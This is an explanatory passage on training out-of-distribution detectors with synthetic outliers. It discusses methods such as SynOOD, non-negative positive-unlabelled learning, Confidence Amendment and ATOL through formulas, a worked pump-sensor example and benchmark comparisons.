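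GCOS also changes the training loss, so these results don't isolate the effect of outlier placement. Some other experiments use GCOS outliers with VOS's loss. Compared with VOS, this raised AUROC from 70.52% to 80.05% on eye diseases but lowered it from 94.71% to 93.21% on the coloured digits. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the average over four OOD datasets fell from 90.77% to 88.28%, and with CIFAR-100 it barely changed. The new outliers seem to help on some data, but these comparisons change both the direction and the distance of the outliers, so they don't isolate the effect of distance. Karzanov and Detyniecki chose the 95% and 99% percentiles because they match common significance levels, and kept them fixed when testing other settings.

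### Following the gradient of an OOD score

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SynOOD, a method that starts from real photographs and uses an existing OOD score to adjust them. For a photograph of a panda, a language model that accepts images lists what else is in the scene, such as bamboo or a railing. An image generator then redraws the scene around those things, ideally without the panda. An ordinary classifier scores the result, and SynOOD uses the gradient of that score to change the generator's initial random noise. It repeats this three times.

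The score is based on the classifier's outputs g_k for the K classes. Li and colleagues give the loss as

L = m − τ · ln Σ_k exp(g_k(x)/τ)

where τ is a constant that controls smoothing and m is a threshold for OOD inputs. Because m is a constant, it has no effect on the gradient, so this loss doesn't stop the image at the threshold. What limits the movement is the number and size of the updates, together with how much of the original photograph the generator keeps. The sign also needs checking before anyone reuses the formula. Lowering L as written raises the class scores, which would make the image look more like ID data, while the accompanying description has the image moving away from its original subject.

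Leaving out the original subject doesn't guarantee a correct label. In one example, lipsticks become flowers, but ImageNet, the ID dataset, has a class for daisies. Another example shows the components of a cheeseburger separately, and people could disagree about whether the result is still a cheeseburger.

Li and colleagues use the images to fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Their baseline, NegLabel, compares each picture with the names of the ID classes and with thousands of other words. SynOOD lowered the average FPR95 across four OOD datasets from 25.40% to 14.27% and raised the average AUROC from 94.21% to 97.01%. Most of the gain came from photographs of places and textures.

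On a separate benchmark that sorts OOD data by similarity to ImageNet, SynOOD lowered FPR95 from 25.73% to 17.11% on the distant group and from 74.74% to 71.68% on the near group. As with BOOD, the benefit was smaller for the near group, which contains the difficult inputs that near-boundary outliers are meant to address. The fine-tuning may have improved CLIP's use of the other words in general, which would also help with distant inputs.

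Li and colleagues tested SynOOD's generator by replacing its images with ones that a diffusion model generated directly from words outside the ID classes. FPR95 was 21.93% with the replacements and 14.27% with SynOOD's images. The replacements don't start from ID photographs, so they differ from SynOOD's images in background, style and content as well as distance from the boundary. Running SynOOD with different numbers of gradient updates, including none, would come closer to isolating the effect of distance.

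### What the rules assume about the shape of the data

Each rule depends on an estimate of where ID data end, and the wavy circle from *phepy* illustrates how much these estimates differ. GCOS starts from the class mean, which lies in the empty middle of the circle. On a plain circle in two dimensions, the data vary equally in both directions, so with the 90% setting neither direction counts as low-variance and the method has no direction to move in. With a lower setting, it would place its outliers just outside the circle and none in the middle, where the detector could then accept any input. A flow can in principle learn that the middle is unlikely. The ideal directions in Tyree and colleagues' test of t-poking lead away from the circle on both sides. BOOD can't run on the circle or the pump because it needs at least two ID classes.

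| Method | What determines the distance | Assumption about ID data | Test that varies distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-poking | Mean confidence on ID inputs | The chosen step lengths suit all parts of the data | Adjusted and random step lengths |
| Flow | Likelihood rank among k candidates | The fitted density is accurate, and rare inputs can count as OOD | Number of candidates |
| BOOD | Change of predicted class, then c steps | The space between classes is mostly empty | Number of extra steps |
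| GCOS | Two percentiles of a strangeness score | Each class forms one roughly elliptical cloud | None |
| SynOOD | Gradient updates and how much of the photograph remains | The classifier's score distinguishes ID from OOD images | None |

In the experiments with the flow and with BOOD, detection was best at an intermediate distance, as expected from the trade-off. But those distances were found by measuring detection on real OOD data, which someone training on synthetic outliers usually doesn't have. t-poking and GCOS need only ID data to set the distance. Of the two, t-poking is easier for the pump's engineer to try, because it doesn't assume elliptical classes and works with any generator that has an adjustable step.

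## Can a detector learn from outliers whose labels are unreliable?

Filtering and careful placement aim to make the outlier labels correct. An engineer can also leave some wrong labels in place and change the training objective to allow for them. The objective can treat synthetic outliers as unlabelled, give them labels between ID and OOD, or use generated data for a separate task in which the labels are correct by construction.

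### Treating outliers as unlabelled data

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on examples of one class and a second set that may contain both classes. For a detector, the real readings are the known class, and the synthetic outliers are the unlabelled set. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) sorts earlier methods into two groups. The first group picks out the unlabelled examples that probably belong to the other class and trains on those, which is a form of filtering. The second treats every unlabelled example as the other class but gives it a smaller weight, and depends on choosing the weights well. Du Plessis and colleagues found a way to avoid choosing weights.

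Suppose that a share a of the synthetic outliers follows the ID distribution and the rest follows a distribution of true outliers, p_out:

q(x) = a p(x) + (1 − a) p_out(x)

The average loss over the synthetic outliers splits in the same way:

E over q of [−ln(1 − c)] = a · E over p of [−ln(1 − c)] + (1 − a) · E over p_out of [−ln(1 − c)]

The engineer wants the last term but has no sample from p_out. Moving the ID term to the other side expresses it through averages over data that the engineer does have. The binary loss then becomes

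L = E over p of [−ln c] + r · (E over q of [−ln(1 − c)] − a · E over p of [−ln(1 − c)])

Each real reading now counts twice, once as ID and once as OOD with a negative sign. The negative term cancels the effect of the mislabelled outliers. Kiryo and colleagues' estimator is this formula with r = 1/a, multiplied by a.

For the pump, a is 0.19. The 190 outliers in the band add 190 times −ln(1 − c) to the loss, and the correction subtracts 0.19 × 1,000 times the same quantity. This leaves only the ID term, so the ideal confidence in the band rises from 0.84 to 1. If the engineer sets a to 0.10 instead, the effect of 90 outliers remains and the ideal confidence is 0.92. Setting a to 0.30 subtracts too much, so the loss in the band falls without limit as confidence approaches 1, even with unlimited data.

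With a correct share, the ideal boundary lies where

p(x) = q(x) · r/(1 + ra)

The correction puts the detector's boundary where an uncorrected detector would put it if trained with r/(1 + ra) outliers per ID sample. With 6,000 outliers for 1,000 pump readings, this lowers the effective number from 6 to 2.8. The detector rejects the band only when the number exceeds 5.26, so the correction prevents that failure. As with the weights, however, an ideal detector could make the same decisions without the correction by using a lower threshold.

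### Why the loss can go below zero

The average loss on true outliers can't be negative, but the estimate can, because it subtracts the loss on 1,000 real readings to cancel the loss on 190 different points. Suppose a flexible network memorises the pump data, giving every synthetic outlier a confidence near 0 and every real reading a confidence of 0.9999. The loss on the synthetic outliers is then almost 0, while the loss from counting a real reading as OOD is 9.21, so the estimated loss on true outliers is about 0 − 0.19 × 9.21 = −1.75. If the network raises its confidence in the real readings to 0.999999, the estimate falls to −2.62, so training continues to favour memorising.

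Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits, with even digits as the known class. They trained a network on 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits, about half of them even. Its estimated training loss went below zero. At first its test error was lower than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits with correct labels, but by the end of training it was higher.

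Their repair is to stop the difference from counting as less than zero:

L = E over p of [−ln c] + r · max(0, E over q of [−ln(1 − c)] − a · E over p of [−ln(1 − c)])

Training uses small batches, and when the difference for a batch falls too low, the algorithm takes a step that raises it again, which undoes some of the memorising. On the digits, this version ended with the lowest test error of the three. The estimate is slightly too high on average because it ignores negative values. Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows, provided the loss on true outliers stays above some positive minimum.

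A large unlabelled set can therefore be more useful than a small, correctly labelled one. For classifiers that aren't too flexible, theory favours the unlabelled set when

a/√(ID samples) + 1/√(unlabelled samples) < (1 − a)/√(labelled outliers)

For the digits, the left side of the condition is 0.054 and the right side is 0.071. This is encouraging for an engineer who can generate any number of outliers, but the condition assumes that the mixture formula describes those outliers and that *a* is known.

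*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the non-negative version of the estimator to classes of very different sizes, and to unlabelled sets whose positive examples are hard to separate from the negative ones. Near-boundary outliers also make the two classes hard to separate.

### The correction as a weight

The engineer can get the same correction by giving each synthetic outlier the weight

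w(x) = 1 − a p(x)/q(x)

Multiplying the weight w(x) by the outlier density q(x) gives q(x) w(x) = q(x) − a p(x), so the weighted loss has the same average as the subtraction. The subtraction requires only the number a, but its estimate can go negative. The weighted loss avoids this if every weight is at least zero, but it requires the density ratio at every outlier.

The weight that Krumbiegel and colleagues use, 1 − p(x)/q(x) with negative values set to zero, corresponds to a = 1. Taken literally, that would mean that every outlier is ID, so this weight needs a justification other than the mixture formula. Their earlier version, which rescales the densities, fits the formula better. In the one-feature example, with standard normal ID data and uniform outliers between −5 and 5, a can't exceed 0.1/0.399 ≈ 0.25, because a larger share would make p_out negative at the centre. At this maximum,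 the weight is 1 − exp(−x²/2), which matches the rescaled version on the reading used earlier.

Any share between 0 and 0.25 is possible in this example:

| Share a | Density of true outliers at the centre | Density near ±5 | Boundary, r = 1 | ID data rejected, r = 1 | ID data rejected, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | ±1.66 | 9.6% | all |
| 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.111 | ±1.72 | 8.5% | all |
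| 0.25 | 0 | 0.133 | ±1.79 | 7.3% | 41% |

All three rows describe the same p and the same q. More data would make the estimates of both densities more precise but wouldn't show which row is right, because the rows differ only in p_out, which nobody observes separately.

One way to determine the share is to assume that true outliers never occur in some part of the ID data. The share is then the smallest value of q(x)/p(x), which is 0.25 here. The assumption fails if a worn part can produce any normal reading, including the most typical ones. Kiryo and colleagues treat the share as known and point to methods for estimating it from the two sets of data, but any such method has to rule out all but one row of the table. For images, inspecting a sample of the outliers by hand adds information that the densities don't contain.

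### Do invented outliers fit the mixture?

The mixture formula is a natural description of observed unlabelled data. If the engineer has a log of the pump's ordinary use with the faults unmarked, the normal readings in it should follow p. ID-like synthetic outliers may not follow p, because the generator determines their distribution.

This makes no difference if the outliers are uniform and the readings fill the band evenly. But suppose, as in an earlier example, that readings are 20 times as dense as the outliers at the pump's usual speed and only twice as dense at speeds it rarely uses. If 19% of the outliers still fall in the band, most of these are at the rare speeds, whereas most real readings are at the usual one. At most 1/20 of the outliers, or 5%, can follow p, so the correction cancels only about a quarter of the mislabelled outliers. The ideal confidence stays at 0.69 at the rare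 speeds. Setting a to 0.19, the fraction of outliers that are normal, would subtract far too much at the usual speed and still too little at the rare ones.

A generator that samples only the tails fits even worse. If all its outliers lie beyond ±2 in the one-feature example, none are at the centre, so a has to be 0 and the formula makes no correction, even though 4.6% of ID inputs also lie beyond ±2. The correction works best for generators whose mistakes look like typical ID data. The failed edits by Ilyas and colleagues, which replaced a car with another car, may be close to this case.

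The engineer could avoid the problem by using the log as the unlabelled set. But if 99% of the log is normal, subtraction leaves the other 1% as a small difference between two large averages, which random variation can easily hide.

### Labels between ID and OOD

A soft label is a target between the two classes. If a synthetic outlier at x has the target s(x), where 0 means OOD and 1 means ID, its loss is −s ln c − (1 − s) ln(1 − c). The ideal confidence is then

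c(x) = (p(x) + r q(x) s(x)) / (p(x) + r q(x))

Setting the target to 0.5 for the outliers in the pump's band raises the confidence there from 0.84 to 0.92. Using a weight of 0.5 instead raises it to 0.91.

Weighting and soft labels differ more where there are no real readings. A weighted outlier still has the label OOD, so the ideal confidence is 0 unless the weight is 0. With a soft label, the ideal confidence equals the target. If a synthetic outlier among the missing cold starts has a target of 0.3, the ideal detector gives the pump's first winter reading a confidence of 0.3 instead of 0. A real fault with the same target also gets 0.3. If the target is above 0.5, the detector accepts both at the usual threshold. Soft labels therefore help with gaps in the data only if the engineer has a good way to set the targets.

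*Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) sets the targets according to how far an image has progressed from noise to ID data. Its method, Confidence Amendment, starts with random noise and changes it over 1,000 steps to raise a trained classifier's confidence in one class. Every intermediate image becomes a training example. One version of the method also pulls the image towards a real training image of that class. The other uses general constraints on what images look like instead of the training data.

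The classifier is sometimes highly confident about images that are still mostly noise, so its predictions need correcting. The target blends the classifier's class probabilities with equal probabilities for all classes. After t steps, the weight on the classifier's prediction is (t/1000)^10. The table shows the target for the favoured class when there are ten classes and the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.99.

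| Step | Weight on the classifier's prediction | Target for the favoured class |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 800 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 900 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 950 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 990 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.99 |

A second network learns to match these targets, and its largest class probability is the ID score. The original classifier stays unchanged, so mistakes in the targets can harm detection but not the main task. (Anyone implementing the method should follow the equation for the blend, because the published pseudocode swaps the two weights and would teach the network to be confident about noise.)

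The target depends on the step number, not on how much the image resembles ID data. An image that becomes recognisable at step 700 follows the same schedule as one that never does. The first gets a target close to that of noise, which is a label conflict, and the second ends with whatever confidence the classifier assigns it.

Zhao and colleagues varied the exponent from 0 to 100 and found that detection improved as it increased. An exponent of 0 means trusting the classifier at every step, so correcting its confidence helps. It is less clear whether gradual labels help. With an exponent of 100, the weight is 0.006 at step 950 and 0.37 at step 990, so nearly all the images have the same target as plain outliers. The trend suggests that the main benefit comes from distrusting the classifier on unfinished images. A comparison with hard labels would show whether the intermediate targets improve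 detection further.

The table gives average AUROC over eight OOD test sets. The last column shows the best of six competing methods that also use the ID training data.

| ID data | Confidence Amendment, without training data | Confidence Amendment, with training data | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.63% | 95.78% | 95.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.09% | 84.86% | 83.57% |
| ImageNet | 86.87% | 87.32% | 85.64% |

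The average gains are modest. On test sets similar to the ID data, the version that pulls images towards real ones did better than the version without training data on CIFAR-10, but worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the hardest ImageNet test set, for example, its AUROC was 68.84%, compared with 73.56% for the other version. Late in the process, its images may be almost copies of real photographs but still have targets well below 1, which would create a conflict close to the ID data. This is only a possible explanation, because the two versions also differ in how they make images.

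*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (December 2025) takes a coarser approach to collected images that may be ID or OOD. After some initial training, it calculates an energy score from the classifier's outputs for each labelled ID image, and uses two percentiles of these scores as thresholds to sort the unlabelled images. It adds images that score as clearly ID to the training set with the class the classifier predicts, uses those that score as clearly OOD as outliers, and leaves out the rest until the next round. After the last round, it retrains the network on the resulting selection.

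This avoids forcing a label onto doubtful images. Earlier methods for the same task sorted every image into ID or OOD by clustering, and the paper argues that mistakes made early in training accumulate. The new method reduces that risk, but it still relies on the classifier, which can score an unusual horse as clearly OOD, so that the image is used as an outlier. The same sorting would work on generated images, although the paper develops it for collected ones.

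### Giving the generated data a task of their own

In Auxiliary Task-based OOD Learning (ATOL, 2023), Zheng and colleagues build a second detection problem from generated images alone, with its own ID and OOD classes. They train the network so that what it learns there transfers to real images.

An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. ATOL controls the labels by dividing up the space of these vectors:

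1. Place a small normal distribution in the latent space for each real class. Vectors from the dense regions, where the combined density exceeds a threshold τ, produce "auxiliary ID" images, which carry that class's label.
2. Draw other vectors evenly from a surrounding box, leaving out those dense regions. These produce "auxiliary OOD" images.
3. Adjust the generator so that distances between images correlate with distances between their latent vectors. Vectors from separate regions should then give clearly different images.
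4. Train the classifier on real and auxiliary images together, and pull the features of each auxiliary class towards those of the matching real class.

The network must learn to represent an auxiliary ID image labeled "horse" the way it represents real horses, but the image doesn't have to show a horse.

The training loss has four parts:

L = (classification loss on real ID images) + (classification loss on auxiliary ID images) + λ · (outlier-exposure loss on auxiliary OOD images) + η · (alignment loss)

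The alignment loss is low when an auxiliary image's features resemble those of real images in its own class more than those of real images in other classes. At test time, the ID score is the classifier's largest output before conversion to probabilities.

The method assumes that the auxiliary ID and auxiliary OOD images do not overlap, and that the auxiliary ID images have approximately the same feature distribution as the real ID images. Zheng and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold and the network solves the auxiliary task almost perfectly, the auxiliary OOD images also lie outside the real ID data in the network's feature space. This follows because the network separates auxiliary OOD images from auxiliary ID images, which it represents like real ID images.

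This moves the label conflict but can't remove every case of it. Suppose an auxiliary OOD image is identical to a real photograph of a horse. The network gives identical inputs identical features, so it can't align real horses with the auxiliary horses and also keep this image away from them. The two conditions then can't both hold if the network solves the auxiliary task perfectly. A generated image is unlikely to match a photograph exactly, and the network can use small traces of the generator to tell generated images from photographs. A generated pump reading at speed 5 and current 5.4 has no such traces. ATOL therefore seems much better suited to images than to tables with a few features.

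### What ATOL's results support

The table shows FPR95 results from the 2023 paper, averaged over several OOD test sets. The second column gives the best of five earlier methods that also train on images from a GAN.

| ID data | Best earlier GAN method | ATOL | ATOL with a stronger generator | Outlier exposure with collected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.68% | 14.66% | 8.61% | 10.76% |
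| CIFAR-100 | 70.73% | 55.22% | 36.72% | 39.49% |
| ImageNet | 72.50% | 51.80% | – | 73.80% |

ATOL clearly improved on the earlier GAN methods. Whether it beats detectors that use no outliers depends on the generator. On CIFAR-100, standard ATOL did worse than KNN+, which compares features with those of the nearest training images and had an FPR95 of 51.75%. The 15-point advantage over KNN+ reported in the paper's introduction comes from the stronger generator.

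Zheng and colleagues attribute outlier exposure's poor result on ImageNet to overlap, because ImageNet has so many classes that collected images inevitably contain some of them. This is plausible, especially since their contamination experiment showed how damaging ID images in the outlier set can be. But they didn't repeat the ImageNet run with the overlapping images removed, so other differences between the collected and test images may also have contributed.

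ATOL also works when its generator has random parameters and no training on images. In that setting its FPR95 was 20.78% on CIFAR-10 and 65.69% on CIFAR-100, still better than the earlier GAN methods. An untrained generator is unlikely to produce good near-boundary outliers, so at least part of ATOL's benefit must come from training the detector to separate two classes of images, whatever they show.

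Adding more auxiliary outliers also helped. With 64 real and 64 auxiliary ID images per training batch, raising the number of auxiliary OOD images from 64 to 256 lowered FPR95 from 19.60% to 14.21% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.26% to 55.03% on CIFAR-100. Where outliers overlap with ID data, adding more of them lowers confidence in the ID data, so the improvement is consistent with labels that rarely conflict. More varied outliers could also explain it.

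The ablations remove one part of ATOL at a time. The last row, from a separate comparison in the paper, shows the plain classifier with the same scoring rule.

| Version | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ATOL | 14.54% | 55.06% |
| Without feature alignment | 22.29% | 74.20% |
| Without distance-preserving generator | 41.13% | 82.80% |
| Without latent separation | 87.64% | 92.90% |
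| Plain classifier, no generated images | 33.52% | 71.27% |

On CIFAR-100, removing any one part of ATOL makes it worse than the plain classifier. The method therefore needs all of its parts, which makes it harder to adapt to a new problem.

Removing the latent separation is by far the most damaging change, reducing AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 51.34%, close to chance. The resulting overlap is between two sets of generated images, one labeled auxiliary ID and the other auxiliary OOD. This label conflict affects real images only because the alignment loss ties them to the auxiliary ID class, so the result doesn't measure what happens when synthetic outliers overlap with real ID data.

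The result is puzzling even as a test of overlap within the artificial task. The normal distributions have a variance of 0.1 in each dimension, and the box around them is much wider. Fewer than one in a million vectors drawn evenly from the box would land in the dense regions by chance, even with CIFAR-10's ten classes and only eight latent dimensions, the smallest number that Zheng and colleagues tried. Dropping the threshold τ should therefore barely change the training data. The tested version may have differed in some other way that the paper doesn't describe, for example by drawing both kinds of vector from similar distributions. The experiment shows that the auxiliary task can fail badly, but someone would need to repeat it with a measured amount of overlap to find out how much overlap causes the failure.

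The benchmark figures also benefit from information many users lack. Zheng and colleagues chose ATOL's settings by measuring OOD detection on validation datasets. On CIFAR-100, raising only the variance of the latent distributions from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered FPR95 from 62.82% to 56.06%. An engineer without real OOD examples couldn't choose settings this way.

All the methods in these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier, before the diffusion-based generators described in the previous section. BOOD, from 2025, had an average FPR95 of 10.67% on CIFAR-100, far below ATOL's best average of 36.72%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two averages cover different test sets. BOOD also relies on an image generator that supplies much more outside information. ATOL's lead over the GAN methods of its time is therefore weak evidence that tolerating wrong labels works better than placing outliers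 with a modern generator. The two ideas are also compatible, since ATOL improved each time its generator did.
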